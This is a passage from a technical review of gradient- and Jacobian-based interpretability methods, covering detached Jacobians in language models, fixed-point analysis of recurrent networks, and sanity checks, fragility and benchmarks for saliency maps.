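The output actually rises by 0.109. The true derivative predicts this change well but does not reproduce the output of 1.76.

This advantage of the true derivative follows from its definition. As a change $\delta$ shrinks, the error of the prediction $J\delta$ shrinks faster than $\delta$. Any other matrix $M$ has an additional error of $(J - M)\delta$, which shrinks only in proportion to $\delta$. For small enough changes, the true Jacobian is therefore more accurate in every direction where the two matrices give different predictions.

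Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) say in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* that detached Jacobians cannot describe a model's sensitivity to perturbations. They multiplied the true Jacobians of all the layers in Llama 3.1 8B and found that the product effectively preserved only about 7 of 4,096 directions. Golden had found a similar narrowing with detached Jacobians. Fernando and Guitchounts consider this agreement strong evidence that the narrowing is real, although the two studies measured it differently.

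### Whether exactness amounts to an explanation

The argument for exact methods is that an exact matrix produces the network's own output, while an approximation may misrepresent the network. Because a linear function is easy to understand, the matrix should also show how the network computed its output.

But a matrix can reproduce one output without containing any information about the network. For any input $x$ and output $y$, the matrix

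$$M = \frac{y\,x^\top}{\|x\|^2}$$

satisfies $Mx = y$ exactly. In the small network at $(4, 1)$, this gives $(1.65, 0.41)$, which reproduces the output of 7 but has nothing to do with the network's weights. A tiny reconstruction error confirms that the program has done the algebra correctly. The case for the detached Jacobian has to rest on how it follows the model's operations, and there the researcher has a choice. In the gated unit, one way of freezing credits the whole output to $x_2$ and the other credits it all to $x_1$, and both are exact.

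For a ReLU network's Jacobian, the same formula holds throughout a region of inputs, but the region may be too small for this to help. Mohan and colleagues called their interpretations "very local" because small changes to an image switch units on or off and change the matrix. The detached Jacobian is exact only at the input where it was computed. Golden expects it to be very different a short distance away, but argues that this matters less for language models because their inputs are words, with nothing in between. Golden is right about the inputs, but people often want to know what would happen if one word in a prompt were different, and the matrix for the original prompt doesn't reliably predict this.

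Golden applied matrices to new prompts to steer the model. A matrix computed from "The Golden Gate", mixed into a middle layer, made Qwen 3 8B continue "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". Golden takes this as evidence that the matrices capture meaning. However, a matrix with one dominant singular value sends almost every input in nearly the same direction, up to sign. Steering with such a matrix would work much like adding a fixed vector, a standard steering technique, and the result would be weak evidence of how the model processes the new prompt.

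An exact matrix can also be hard to read. In Llama 3.2 3B, the detached Jacobian has about 9.4 million entries for each token. The rows of a denoiser's Jacobian are easier to interpret because they are images that can be compared with the input. Chu and colleagues could read the weights for boots and bags, but described those for coats and pullovers as cluttered. Restricting the network's weights to be sparse and non-negative made them much clearer and lowered test accuracy only from 86.8 to 86.7 percent. The original matrix was already exact, so the explanation improved because the network had changed. In the language models, the singular vectors of early layers did not translate into intelligible words.

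A matrix that reproduces a network's output exactly can still be less useful than the network's activations for other tasks. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) arranges gradient times input for every class, plus one column for the biases, in a matrix whose rows add up exactly to the class scores. The paper tests whether this matrix helps detect images altered slightly to fool a classifier. The activations of the last hidden layer worked better than the matrix in five of six detectors and against all 16 kinds of attack.

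Finally, the matrix holds the on-off pattern fixed, even though determining that pattern is part of the computation. The inequalities that Chu and colleagues extract describe how the input determines the pattern, and for ten hidden units a person can examine them all. The detached Jacobian has no equivalent. It includes the attention weights but not how the model computed them, so it can't explain why the model attended to "bridge" rather than "Marin".

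## Recurrent networks: the Jacobian of the hidden state at fixed points

At each step of a sequence, a recurrent network computes a new hidden state from the previous hidden state and the current input:

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad J^{\text{rec}} = \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}, \qquad J^{\text{inp}} = \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

The input Jacobian $J^{\text{inp}}$ gives a word's immediate effect on the state, and saliency maps for recurrent text models depend on it. The recurrent Jacobian $J^{\text{rec}}$ determines how that effect changes over later steps. Because $F$ is the same function at every step, a small change $\delta$ in the state becomes approximately $(J^{\text{rec}})^k\delta$ after $k$ steps, as long as the Jacobian stays constant. The network's memory therefore depends on which changes persist under repeated multiplication by $J^{\text{rec}}$.

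### Eigenvalues as memory

Singular vectors describe a single multiplication. For repeated multiplication, the useful directions are the eigenvectors, which the matrix rescales without turning. The scaling factor is the eigenvalue. Take a network with two hidden units and a recurrent Jacobian with rows $(1, 0.5)$ and $(0, 0.5)$. Its eigenvalues are 1.0, for the direction $(1, 0)$, and 0.5, for the direction $(1, -1)$. This is what happens to three changes in the state:

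| Steps | Change (1, 0) | Change (1, −1) | Change (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (0.25, −0.25) | (0.75, 0.25) |
| 5 | (1, 0) | (0.03, −0.03) | (0.97, 0.03) |
| 10 | (1, 0) | (0.001, −0.001) | (0.999, 0.001) |

The first change persists in the network, and the second disappears. The third also persists but moves from the second unit to the first. The amount that persists is the sum of the change's two entries, which is its dot product with $(1, 1)$. This vector is the left eigenvector for the eigenvalue 1.0, and it determines how much of an input the network retains. The ordinary, or right, eigenvector $(1, 0)$ is the direction in which the network stores the retained amount.

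An eigenvalue above 1 makes a change grow; at 1.1, the change is 2.6 times as large after ten steps. For an eigenvalue $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the time constant $\tau = 1/|\ln \lambda|$ is the number of steps in which a change shrinks to 37 percent of its size. The time constant is 1.4 steps for $\lambda = 0.5$, about 100 for 0.99 and about 1,000 for 0.999, so a long memory requires an eigenvalue very close to 1.

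### Finding the points where the state stops moving

In a nonlinear network, the recurrent Jacobian changes with the hidden state. At a fixed point, where $F(h^*, 0) = h^*$, the state does not change, so the same Jacobian applies at every step.

A single unit with $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)$ has fixed points at $-0.96$, 0 and 0.96 when there is no input. The derivative $\partial h_t/\partial h_{t-1}$ is 0.17 at the outer two, so the state returns there after a small disturbance. These stable points are called attractors, and they let the unit store one bit. At 0 the derivative is 2, so the state moves away in whichever direction it was pushed. If the state is at $-0.96$, an input pulse of 1.8 takes it to $-0.11$, and it then returns to $-0.96$. A pulse of 2.0 takes it to 0.08, just past the unstable point, and it then moves to 0.96.

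Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, gave a general procedure for finding such points in trained networks. They minimised half the squared length of the update,

$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|F(h, 0) - h\|^2$$

starting from many states that the network had visited while doing its task. They then computed the Jacobian at each point they found and read off its eigenvalues and eigenvectors. (Their networks ran in continuous time, where an eigenvalue near 0 plays the role that 1 plays here.) Simply running a network forward finds only attractors, and running it backward finds only points that are unstable in every direction. Minimising $q$ also finds saddle points, which are stable in some directions and unstable in others.

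The procedure also finds slow points, where the update is small but not zero. Linearisation is still useful near a slow point if the linear term is larger than both the update at that point and the second-order term of the Taylor series.

#### A three-bit memory

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three bits. Each bit had its own input, and after a brief pulse of $+1$ or $-1$, the network had to set that bit's output to the same value and hold it. A search from 600 starting states found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of three bits. Another 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction. The last two had four unstable directions and no obvious role in the task.

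The saddles controlled the switches between memories. When Sussillo and Barak started the network just to either side of a saddle along its unstable direction, it went to a different memory on each side. As they gradually increased the size of a pulse from 0 to 1, the state came closer to the saddle and, once the pulse was large enough, crossed to the new memory, much as the single unit does at 0. Some pairs of memories had more than one saddle between them. Nobody had designed the network to work this way.

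A second network, with 200 units, produced sine waves at 51 frequencies. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian at its fixed points closely predicted each frequency, even though the hidden state circled far from those points.

A third network, with 100 units, had to output the average of the last two numbers it received. It stored them on a plane of slow points, each with two directions along which activity barely decayed. Sussillo and Barak replaced this network with a series of linear systems, always using the one for the slow point nearest to the current state. The linear systems were much less accurate at moving the previous number into its new place (mean squared error 0.074) than at storing a new number (0.0067).

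### Selecting the relevant input

In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), Mante, Sussillo and colleagues used this kind of analysis to study attention to one of two inputs. Monkeys watched coloured moving dots, and a cue told them whether to report the main direction of motion or the main colour. The researchers trained a recurrent network on the same task. Both kinds of evidence entered the network whichever cue was present, so the network wasn't simply blocking the irrelevant kind at the input.

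For each cue, the network had a line of approximately stable points, called a line attractor, along which it added up evidence. The left eigenvector for the slow direction was aligned with the relevant evidence and nearly at right angles to the irrelevant evidence. The cue is a constant input that moves the state to a region where the units have different slopes, which changes the recurrent Jacobian and its left eigenvector.

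Two units are enough to reproduce the effect. Suppose motion evidence pushes the state along $(0, 1)$ and colour evidence pushes it along $(1, -1)$:

| | Motion cue | Colour cue |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of the recurrent Jacobian | (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5) | (1, 0) and (0, 0.5) |
| Eigenvalues | 1.0 and 0.5 | 1.0 and 0.5 |
| Left eigenvector for 1.0 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Motion evidence retained | 1 | 0 |
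| Colour evidence retained | 0 | 1 |

The eigenvalues and the storage direction $(1, 0)$ are the same with both cues, but the network retains different evidence.

This explains the trained network better than it explains the monkeys. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted linear models to the monkeys' neural recordings and found that a model in which the cue changes the recurrent dynamics fitted as well as one in which it subtly changes the inputs. The recurrent dynamics matter even in the second model, because, as *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* points out, a change in the input affects the decision only if it is aligned with the direction that the recurrent dynamics select.

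### Line attractors in sentiment classifiers

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the method to networks that classify text as positive or negative. They trained a simple recurrent network and three gated ones (an LSTM, a GRU and an update gate network) on 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 IMDB film reviews and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

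In the LSTM trained on Yelp, two or three directions accounted for about 90 percent of the variance in the hidden state. The roughly 500 approximate fixed points lay along a curve. At these points, the slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two about 100 words. The average review had about 175 words, so the network could retain only a few numbers from the beginning of a review to the end.

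Near a fixed point, the effect of a word $x$ that comes $k$ steps before the end is approximately

$$(J^{\text{rec}})^k J^{\text{inp}} x \approx r_1\,\big(\ell_1 \cdot J^{\text{inp}} x\big)$$

where $\ell_1$ and $r_1$ are the left and right eigenvectors for the eigenvalue closest to 1. The number in brackets was positive for words like "amazing", negative for words like "horrible" and close to zero for neutral words. The vector $r_1$ pointed along the curve of fixed points. Each emotional word therefore moved the state a little way along the line, and the final position gave the answer. Maheswaranathan and colleagues concluded that the networks were mainly counting positive and negative words. They found the same mechanism in nearly every combination of network and dataset, though the simple recurrent network trained on Yelp had an unstable oscillation.

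The linear approximation, which used the Jacobians at the nearest fixed point, predicted single steps well. The error in the next state was about 10 percent of the state's length. Over a whole review these errors accumulated, and the linearised LSTM classified reviews much less accurately than the original. A linear model trained directly on the reviews was only about 3 percentage points worse than the LSTM, so counting words is nearly enough for the task.

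Counting also ignores word order. On Yelp, a bag-of-words classifier, which adds up one weight per word, reached 93.4 percent accuracy, compared with 95.8 percent for the GRU. The line attractor doesn't explain this difference. On IMDB, however, the bag-of-words classifier beat all four recurrent networks.

### How "not" changes the next word

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, looked for the missing mechanism in the GRU trained on Yelp. Shuffling the words of the test reviews lowered the GRU's accuracy by about 4 percentage points, so it used word order.

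A two-number network shows the mechanism they found. Let $v$ be the running sentiment and $m$ a record of recent negation:

$$v_t = v_{t-1} + (1 - 2m_{t-1})\,x_t, \qquad m_t = 0.5\,m_{t-1} + n_t$$

Here $x_t$ is 1 for "good" and $-1$ for "bad", and $n_t$ is 1 for "not" and 0 otherwise. Every state with $m = 0$ is a fixed point, so these states form a line attractor. On the line, the derivative of $v_t$ with respect to $x_t$ is 1, so "bad" lowers $v$ by 1. The word "not" moves the state off the line to $m = 1$, where this derivative is $-1$, so "not bad" raises $v$ by 1. As $m$ decays, the derivative returns to 1. A linearisation on the line uses a derivative of 1 throughout, so it wrongly predicts that "not bad" lowers the sentiment.

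Maheswaranathan and Sussillo therefore also computed the input Jacobian away from the line, to find words that act like "not" in the GRU. They started from a point on the line, fed in one of the 10,000 most common words, and measured how much $J^{\text{inp}}$ had changed. Most words hardly changed it, but the exceptions included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", and less obvious words such as "zero" and "poisoning". After "not", the input Jacobian gave positive words a more negative effect and negative words a more positive one. After "extremely", it strengthened the effects of both positive and negative words.

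Two directions explained 96.2 percent of the variance in where these modifier words moved the state. The state decayed along them with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words, which broadly agrees with human judgements of how many words a negation affects. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed a three-dimensional modifier subspace from the state at every step, the GRU's accuracy fell about as much as when they shuffled the words. Removing three random dimensions had a negligible effect. This is good evidence that the network needs the modifier subspace to process context.

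They then added the same mechanism to the bag-of-words classifier, giving it modifier words whose effects decay exponentially:

| Model | Accuracy on Yelp (%) |
|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57 |
| With modifier words | 95.40 |
| With modifier words and extra weight at the start and end of a review | 95.63 |
| GRU | 95.84 |

The GRU gave extra weight to the first words because its learned starting state lay partly in the modifier subspace, where it acted like "extremely". Words near the end also counted for more because their initial effect had not yet decayed.

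The last classifier closed about 90 percent of the gap between the bag of words and the GRU. The researchers trained it on the reviews rather than extracting it from the GRU, so the result shows that the mechanism can produce most of the accuracy, but not that the two models agree on individual reviews.

### Where linearisation stops working

The Hartman–Grobman theorem, which justifies linearising at a fixed point, excludes eigenvalues of size exactly 1, which a perfect memory needs. The updates $h - h^3$ and $h + h^3$ have the same Jacobian at 0, a derivative of 1, but starting from 0.1, the first slowly returns to 0 and the second slowly moves away. In practice, this matters only if the drift is fast enough to affect the task. Sussillo and Barak had to run the simulation for 1,000 seconds to map the drift in the network that averaged two numbers, while a normal trial lasted about 30 seconds.

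Fixed-point analysis has a more serious limitation when a network operates far from any fixed point. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025), Torre, Viscione and colleagues trained networks to imitate systems that switch at random between hidden states. The paper builds directly on the earlier work, and Mante is a co-author. Without input, each network settled at a single fixed point. With random input, its state moved around closed orbits, and linearising at the fixed point revealed little about them. The team instead computed Jacobians at many places along the orbits and counted the unstable directions. They traced the switches to a small group of "kick neurons" and confirmed this by intervening on the network.

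The original procedure is also still used. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) minimises the same squared update to find fixed points. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) applies this approach to recurrent networks that identify what a user wants. It builds on the finding that the attractor for $N$ classes usually has $N - 1$ dimensions, so it is a line for two classes and a triangle for three.

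### Transformers and repeated updates

An ordinary transformer does not repeat a single update that could settle at a fixed point. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) notes that each layer has its own weights and that there are only between 6 and about 100 layers. The eigenvalues of one layer's Jacobian are therefore a poor guide to memory across layers. For example, a layer with the Jacobian $\mathrm{diag}(1, 0.5)$ keeps the first direction and halves the second, and a layer with $\mathrm{diag}(0.5, 1)$ does the reverse, so together they halve both.

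*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* measures how much a small change in a transformer's hidden state grows over $T$ layers, using $\frac{1}{T}\ln s_i$, where $s_i$ is a singular value of the Jacobian across those layers. It cites Sussillo and Barak as a precedent for studying networks as dynamical systems. Both methods track a small change in the hidden state forward to find the directions that persist, but the transformer measure doesn't require a fixed point.

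*Transformer Dynamics* (2025) found only partial signs of settling in an ordinary language model. The experiments moved the residual stream off its usual path through the layers to see whether it would return. The stream tended to return when moved in lower layers, but the results varied widely when it was moved in later layers.

Looped language models are closer to recurrent networks because they apply the same block of layers repeatedly. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues ran four of them for up to 128 repetitions on mathematics problems. Three settled quickly, with each layer in the block reaching its own fixed point, while the fourth, Ouro, kept drifting. In three other measurements, on ordinary models converted into looped ones, the largest eigenvalue of the linear part of the update had a magnitude between 0.45 and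 0.52. Blayney and colleagues credit earlier work on networks with repeated layers, such as deep equilibrium models, but do not cite Sussillo and Barak.

Looped models store information differently from a line attractor. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) explains that a looped model would forget its prompt if all eigenvalues were below 1 and it received no further input. Many looped models avoid this by feeding the prompt back in at every repetition. In the update $h \leftarrow 0.5h + e$, where $e$ represents the prompt, the state settles at $2e$, so the prompt determines the fixed point. The Jacobian is 0.5 for every prompt, so it shows how fast the state settles but gives no information about the answer.

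*When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) proves that Jacobians computed after a looped model has settled at a fixed point do not constrain the steps it took to get there. Any reasoning the model did in its first few repetitions therefore has to be studied at those repetitions.

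## Tests of whether a gradient explains the network

The argument for treating a gradient map as an explanation is that the derivative is a fact about the function the network computes, so a map of the derivative shows what the network uses to reach its answer.

From 2017, researchers tested whether gradients explain a network, mostly using saliency maps of photographs. They found that some popular maps barely depend on what the network has learned. Other maps do show the derivative, but it can differ greatly between two images that look the same, or describe changes in a score that don't affect the prediction.

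### Randomising the network

If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, erasing the learned weights should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of trained networks with random values, from the top layer down, and compared the maps before and after. They randomised Inception v3, their largest network, in 17 stages, and also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

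In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised over 95 percent of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

| Map | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Changes |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost unchanged | Still covers most of the digit |
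| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Looks similar, but the signs change | Looks similar, but the signs change |

The third row fails because guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the image, as Nie and colleagues had shown. In one test, they gave a VGG16 network trained weights in its convolutional layers and random weights in the fully connected layers above, which turn the detected features into class scores. The guided backpropagation map was almost the same as for the fully trained network. In another test, they altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation map hardly did.

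The maps in the last row look similar because multiplying the gradient by the input makes the image visible in the map. If four pixels have brightness 0, 0, 10 and 8, a gradient of $(2, -1, 3, -2)$ gives products of $(0, 0, 30, -16)$, and an unrelated gradient of $(-1, 3, -2, 4)$ gives $(0, 0, -20, 32)$. The nonzero products have opposite signs in the two maps, but the same two pixels stand out. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network and ranked pixels by absolute value, the maps stayed similar. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

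An edge detector, which involves no network, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. Even the true gradient of an untrained network can trace the edges in an image. In a network with one convolutional filter of 3 by 3 pixels, a ReLU and a sum, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are on. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge. People who see the outline of a bird in a saliency map may therefore mistake a property of the photograph for a property of the classifier.

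A gradient easily passes the weight test, which checks whether randomising a model's weights changes the attribution. The gradient of a linear model is its weights, so randomising them changes it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls such checks necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be uninformative.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

A map can also stay the same because it is correct for both the trained and the random network. In the digit pictures, the digit is the only object, so a trained network should respond mainly to it, and a random network may too. Even a perfect method could then produce similar maps for both.

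Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed tasks that avoid this problem. In one, they placed two ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The pictures came from two groups of classes, and the label depended only on the picture from the first group. They trained a network to 77 percent accuracy. In their examples, the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted only the relevant picture for the trained network, but highlighted both pictures for a random network. Guided backpropagation also passed in tasks with incomplete digits and with digits next to other shapes.

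These results show that guided backpropagation can depend on training. They are compatible with Nie and colleagues' explanation that trained convolutional layers filter out parts of the image before the method reconstructs the rest. A network trained to ignore baboons could filter them out in those layers. But this filtering doesn't make the map sensitive to which class the researcher asks about.

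Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that randomisation tests rank attribution methods differently from a test that blurs parts of the image. On three ImageNet classifiers, they blurred the 30 most highlighted regions of each image one by one and measured how much the prediction weakened. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did much better on this test than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, but worse on the randomisation tests.

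A noisy gradient gets a good score on the randomisation test partly because it is noisy. In this test, a large difference between two maps is a good result. A common measure of similarity depends on how the maps' pixels vary together, so two maps of pure random noise score as very different.

Randomising the top of a network also leaves much of its behaviour intact. If the output of the lower layers doesn't depend on a patch of lake, no weights above them can make the network's output depend on it. Large activations also tend to keep their influence under random weights. Suppose one group of units has activations at least ten times as large as those of another group of the same size. With random weights, when the large group's total contribution is positive, the small group's contribution exceeds it at most about 3 percent of the time. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry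 activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

They concluded that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map at all, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass. Their blurring test is also limited because a map can score well by locating the object, even if it does not depend on how the network chose the class.

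Researchers still use randomisation with these caveats. *Playing the network backward* (2026) applies it to a ResNet-50 classifier and 565 images. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises the last three layers of VGG16 to test SplitLRP, a method that splits the network at a hidden layer. The maps before and after randomisation had a rank correlation of about 1.00 but a structural similarity of only 0.45 to 0.56, so whether a map has changed can depend on the measure.

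### Maps that change when the prediction doesn't

A derivative describes the function at a single input. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested how much the saliency map changes at other inputs that look the same to a person. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that a network classified correctly and randomly moved every pixel value up or down by 8. The predicted labels stayed the same, but on average fewer than 30 percent of the 1,000 most salient pixels remained in the top 1,000, whether the map came from gradients, integrated gradients or DeepLIFT.

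Deliberate changes to the pixels had a stronger effect on the map. Ghorbani and colleagues repeatedly adjusted an image to move the highlighted area from a trailer truck to a cloud above it, while the network still classified the image as a trailer truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate, but deliberate changes still altered its maps.

The small network shows how this happens. At $(2.9, 1)$ its output is 5.7 and its gradient is $(3, -3)$. At $(3.1, 1)$, where $h_2$ has just switched on, the output is 6.1 and the gradient is $(1, -5)$. By gradient magnitude, the two inputs are equally important before $h_2$ switches on, and the second is five times as important as the first afterwards.

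Tiny changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a unit's weighted sum. Suppose a unit has a weight vector of length 1 spread evenly over $d$ inputs, so each weight has magnitude $1/\sqrt{d}$. Changing every input by $\varepsilon$, with the same sign as its weight, raises the weighted sum by $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. For the 150,528 numbers in a VGG16 input, that is $388\varepsilon$, which can be enough to reach a part of the function with a different slope.

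Ghorbani and colleagues pointed out that the gradient is correct at both the original and the altered image. The mistake is to conclude from one correct gradient that the network generally relies on the pixels that gradient highlights.

#### Shattered gradients

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, measured how quickly gradients change with the input in untrained networks. Their networks had a single input and 200 units per layer, and they computed the derivative at 256 points between $-2$ and 2. The derivative changed gradually from point to point with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to its neighbours.

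"The Shattered Gradients Problem" (Balduzzi et al., 2017) proves that for two typical inputs, the correlation between the output's derivatives with respect to a hidden unit $L$ layers below the output is $1/2^L$. The derivative is a sum over paths of active units. About half the units in each layer are on for any given input, and half of those are also on for the other input, so each layer halves the fraction of active paths that the two derivatives share. The correlation is 1/4 two layers below the output and about one in a million at 20 layers. With skip connections and batch normalisation, it falls much more slowly, roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$.

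This result applies directly to hidden layers and suggests that derivatives are steadier near the output. Olah and colleagues reported something similar: in their experience, attributions from high-level features were more consistent than attributions from pixels. But the proof assumes random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected training to reduce the problem.

#### Averaging over noisy copies

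Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, proposed averaging the gradient over many slightly different inputs. They added random noise to $n$ copies of an image and computed

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla S_c(x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

where $S_c$ is the class score and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise.

In the small network, $h_2$ switches on exactly at $(3, 1)$. About half of the noisy copies have a gradient of $(3, -3)$ and the rest have $(1, -5)$, so the average is $(2, -4)$. If $x_1$ rises from 2 to 4, the output rises from 3 to 7, an average slope of 2, which matches the first component of the averaged gradient but not that of either single gradient.

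Smilkov and colleagues averaged gradient maps over noisy copies of each photograph. Judging by eye, they found the maps clearest with noise of 10 to 20 percent of the brightness range, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They acknowledged that the scattered pixels in an ordinary gradient map might reflect how the network works, in which case averaging would hide part of the explanation.

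### Different gradients for the same probabilities

Most classifiers turn their class scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out that adding the same function $g(x)$ to every score changes the gradients but not the probabilities:

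$$\begin{aligned}
\tilde{f}_i(x) &= f_i(x) + g(x) \quad \text{for every class } i \\
\tilde{p}_i &= \frac{e^{f_i + g}}{\sum_j e^{f_j + g}} = \frac{e^g\, e^{f_i}}{e^g \sum_j e^{f_j}} = p_i \\
\nabla \tilde{f}_i &= \nabla f_i + \nabla g
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose the score for "cat" is $2x_1$ and the score for "dog" is $x_2$. Adding $100x_3$ to both scores changes the gradient of the cat score from $(2, 0, 0)$ to $(2, 0, 100)$. A saliency map would now highlight $x_3$, even though $x_3$ has no effect on the probabilities. The gradient still describes the cat score correctly, but that score now includes a term that doesn't affect the decision.

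The same problem arises at a hidden layer, because $g$ can be a function of the hidden activations. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this by applying Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer of a VGG19 network that was altered without changing its probabilities. The heatmap for a soccer ball moved to the upper left corner of the image when computed from the raw scores, but did not change when computed from the probabilities.

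Srinivas and Fleuret advised against using gradients of single scores. A less drastic solution is to use the difference between two scores, which cancels $g$. In the example, the gradient of "cat" minus "dog" is $(2, -1, 0)$ with or without the added term. Differentiating the training loss also removes $g$, but the loss gradient is close to zero when the network is confident. The loss gradient can also mislead because a tiny change to the loss can greatly change its slope. For example, adding $0.001\sin(1{,}000{,}000\,x)$ to a loss changes its value by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 1,000.

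These constructions are artificial, and the gradients of ordinary classifiers do tend to highlight the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggested that this is because the scores also happen to capture what images of each class look like. To test this, they trained two networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained the first in the ordinary way and the second with a penalty that makes its scores a better model of the images. The second network's gradients were better than the first network's own at identifying pixels the first network could do without. A convincing map may therefore partly describe the images in a class rather than how a particular network classifies them.

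### Removing pixels and retraining

If a map highlights the pixels a network uses, removing them should hurt its accuracy. But a photograph full of grey holes is unlike anything in the training set, and that alone can make the network fail.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect. A ResNet-50 network classified 76.68 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent. Most of the original fall therefore came from the unfamiliar images rather than missing information.

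A test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", replaces the pixels that an attribution map highlights most in every training and test image, then trains new networks from scratch. A better map should make accuracy fall further. The experiments removed between 10 and 90 percent of the pixels in three sets of photographs and trained five networks for each condition.

Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than choosing pixels at random, and usually worse. Averaging with SmoothGrad did not help, but squaring the gradients before averaging them, or using their variance, greatly improved the results. Squaring stops positive and negative values from cancelling, as it does when scoring hidden units for pruning.

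Hooker and colleagues discuss a serious limitation of the test, which is that the retrained network is not the one that produced the map. If two regions contain the same information and the original network used only one of them, the retrained network can learn to use the other when the first is removed. Accuracy then stays high even though the map was right.

The shape of the highlighted area also affects the score. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similar, so a new network can often fill in scattered missing pixels but not a missing object. The holes may also trace the object's outline, which could explain why some maps did worse than random choice. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), removing the pixels ranked highest by integrated gradients or guided backpropagation didn't reduce accuracy on small photographs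 until 70 percent of the pixels were gone, while Grad-CAM, which produces smooth heatmaps, did well. Smoothing another method's maps raised its score to a similar level. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that the test favours blurry maps. The poor results for gradients are therefore good evidence that they don't pick out all the useful information in an image, but weaker evidence about what the original network used.

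### Limits on contributions

Measuring contributions instead of sensitivities does not guarantee better predictions about the network. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) considers methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, an input's attribution depends only on its own function.

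Two functions of one input show the difficulty:

$$f(x) = x \qquad\text{and}\qquad k(x) = 3x - 2x^2$$

The functions $f$ and $k$ both equal 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$, so any complete method attributes the full change of 1 to $x$ for both. But if $x$ rises to 1.1, $f$ rises to 1.1 and $k$ falls to 0.88. The attribution therefore doesn't show whether raising the input will raise or lower the output. Linearity extends the problem to functions with many inputs, because adding terms for other inputs leaves the attribution of $x$ unchanged.

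The theorem states that, for moderately rich classes of models, one can't conclude that such attributions help a person predict the effect of changing an input better than guessing, without strong assumptions about the data or the training. The gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. In the example, the gradients at $x = 1$ are 1 and $-1$, which correctly predict the effect of a small change but not of a large one.

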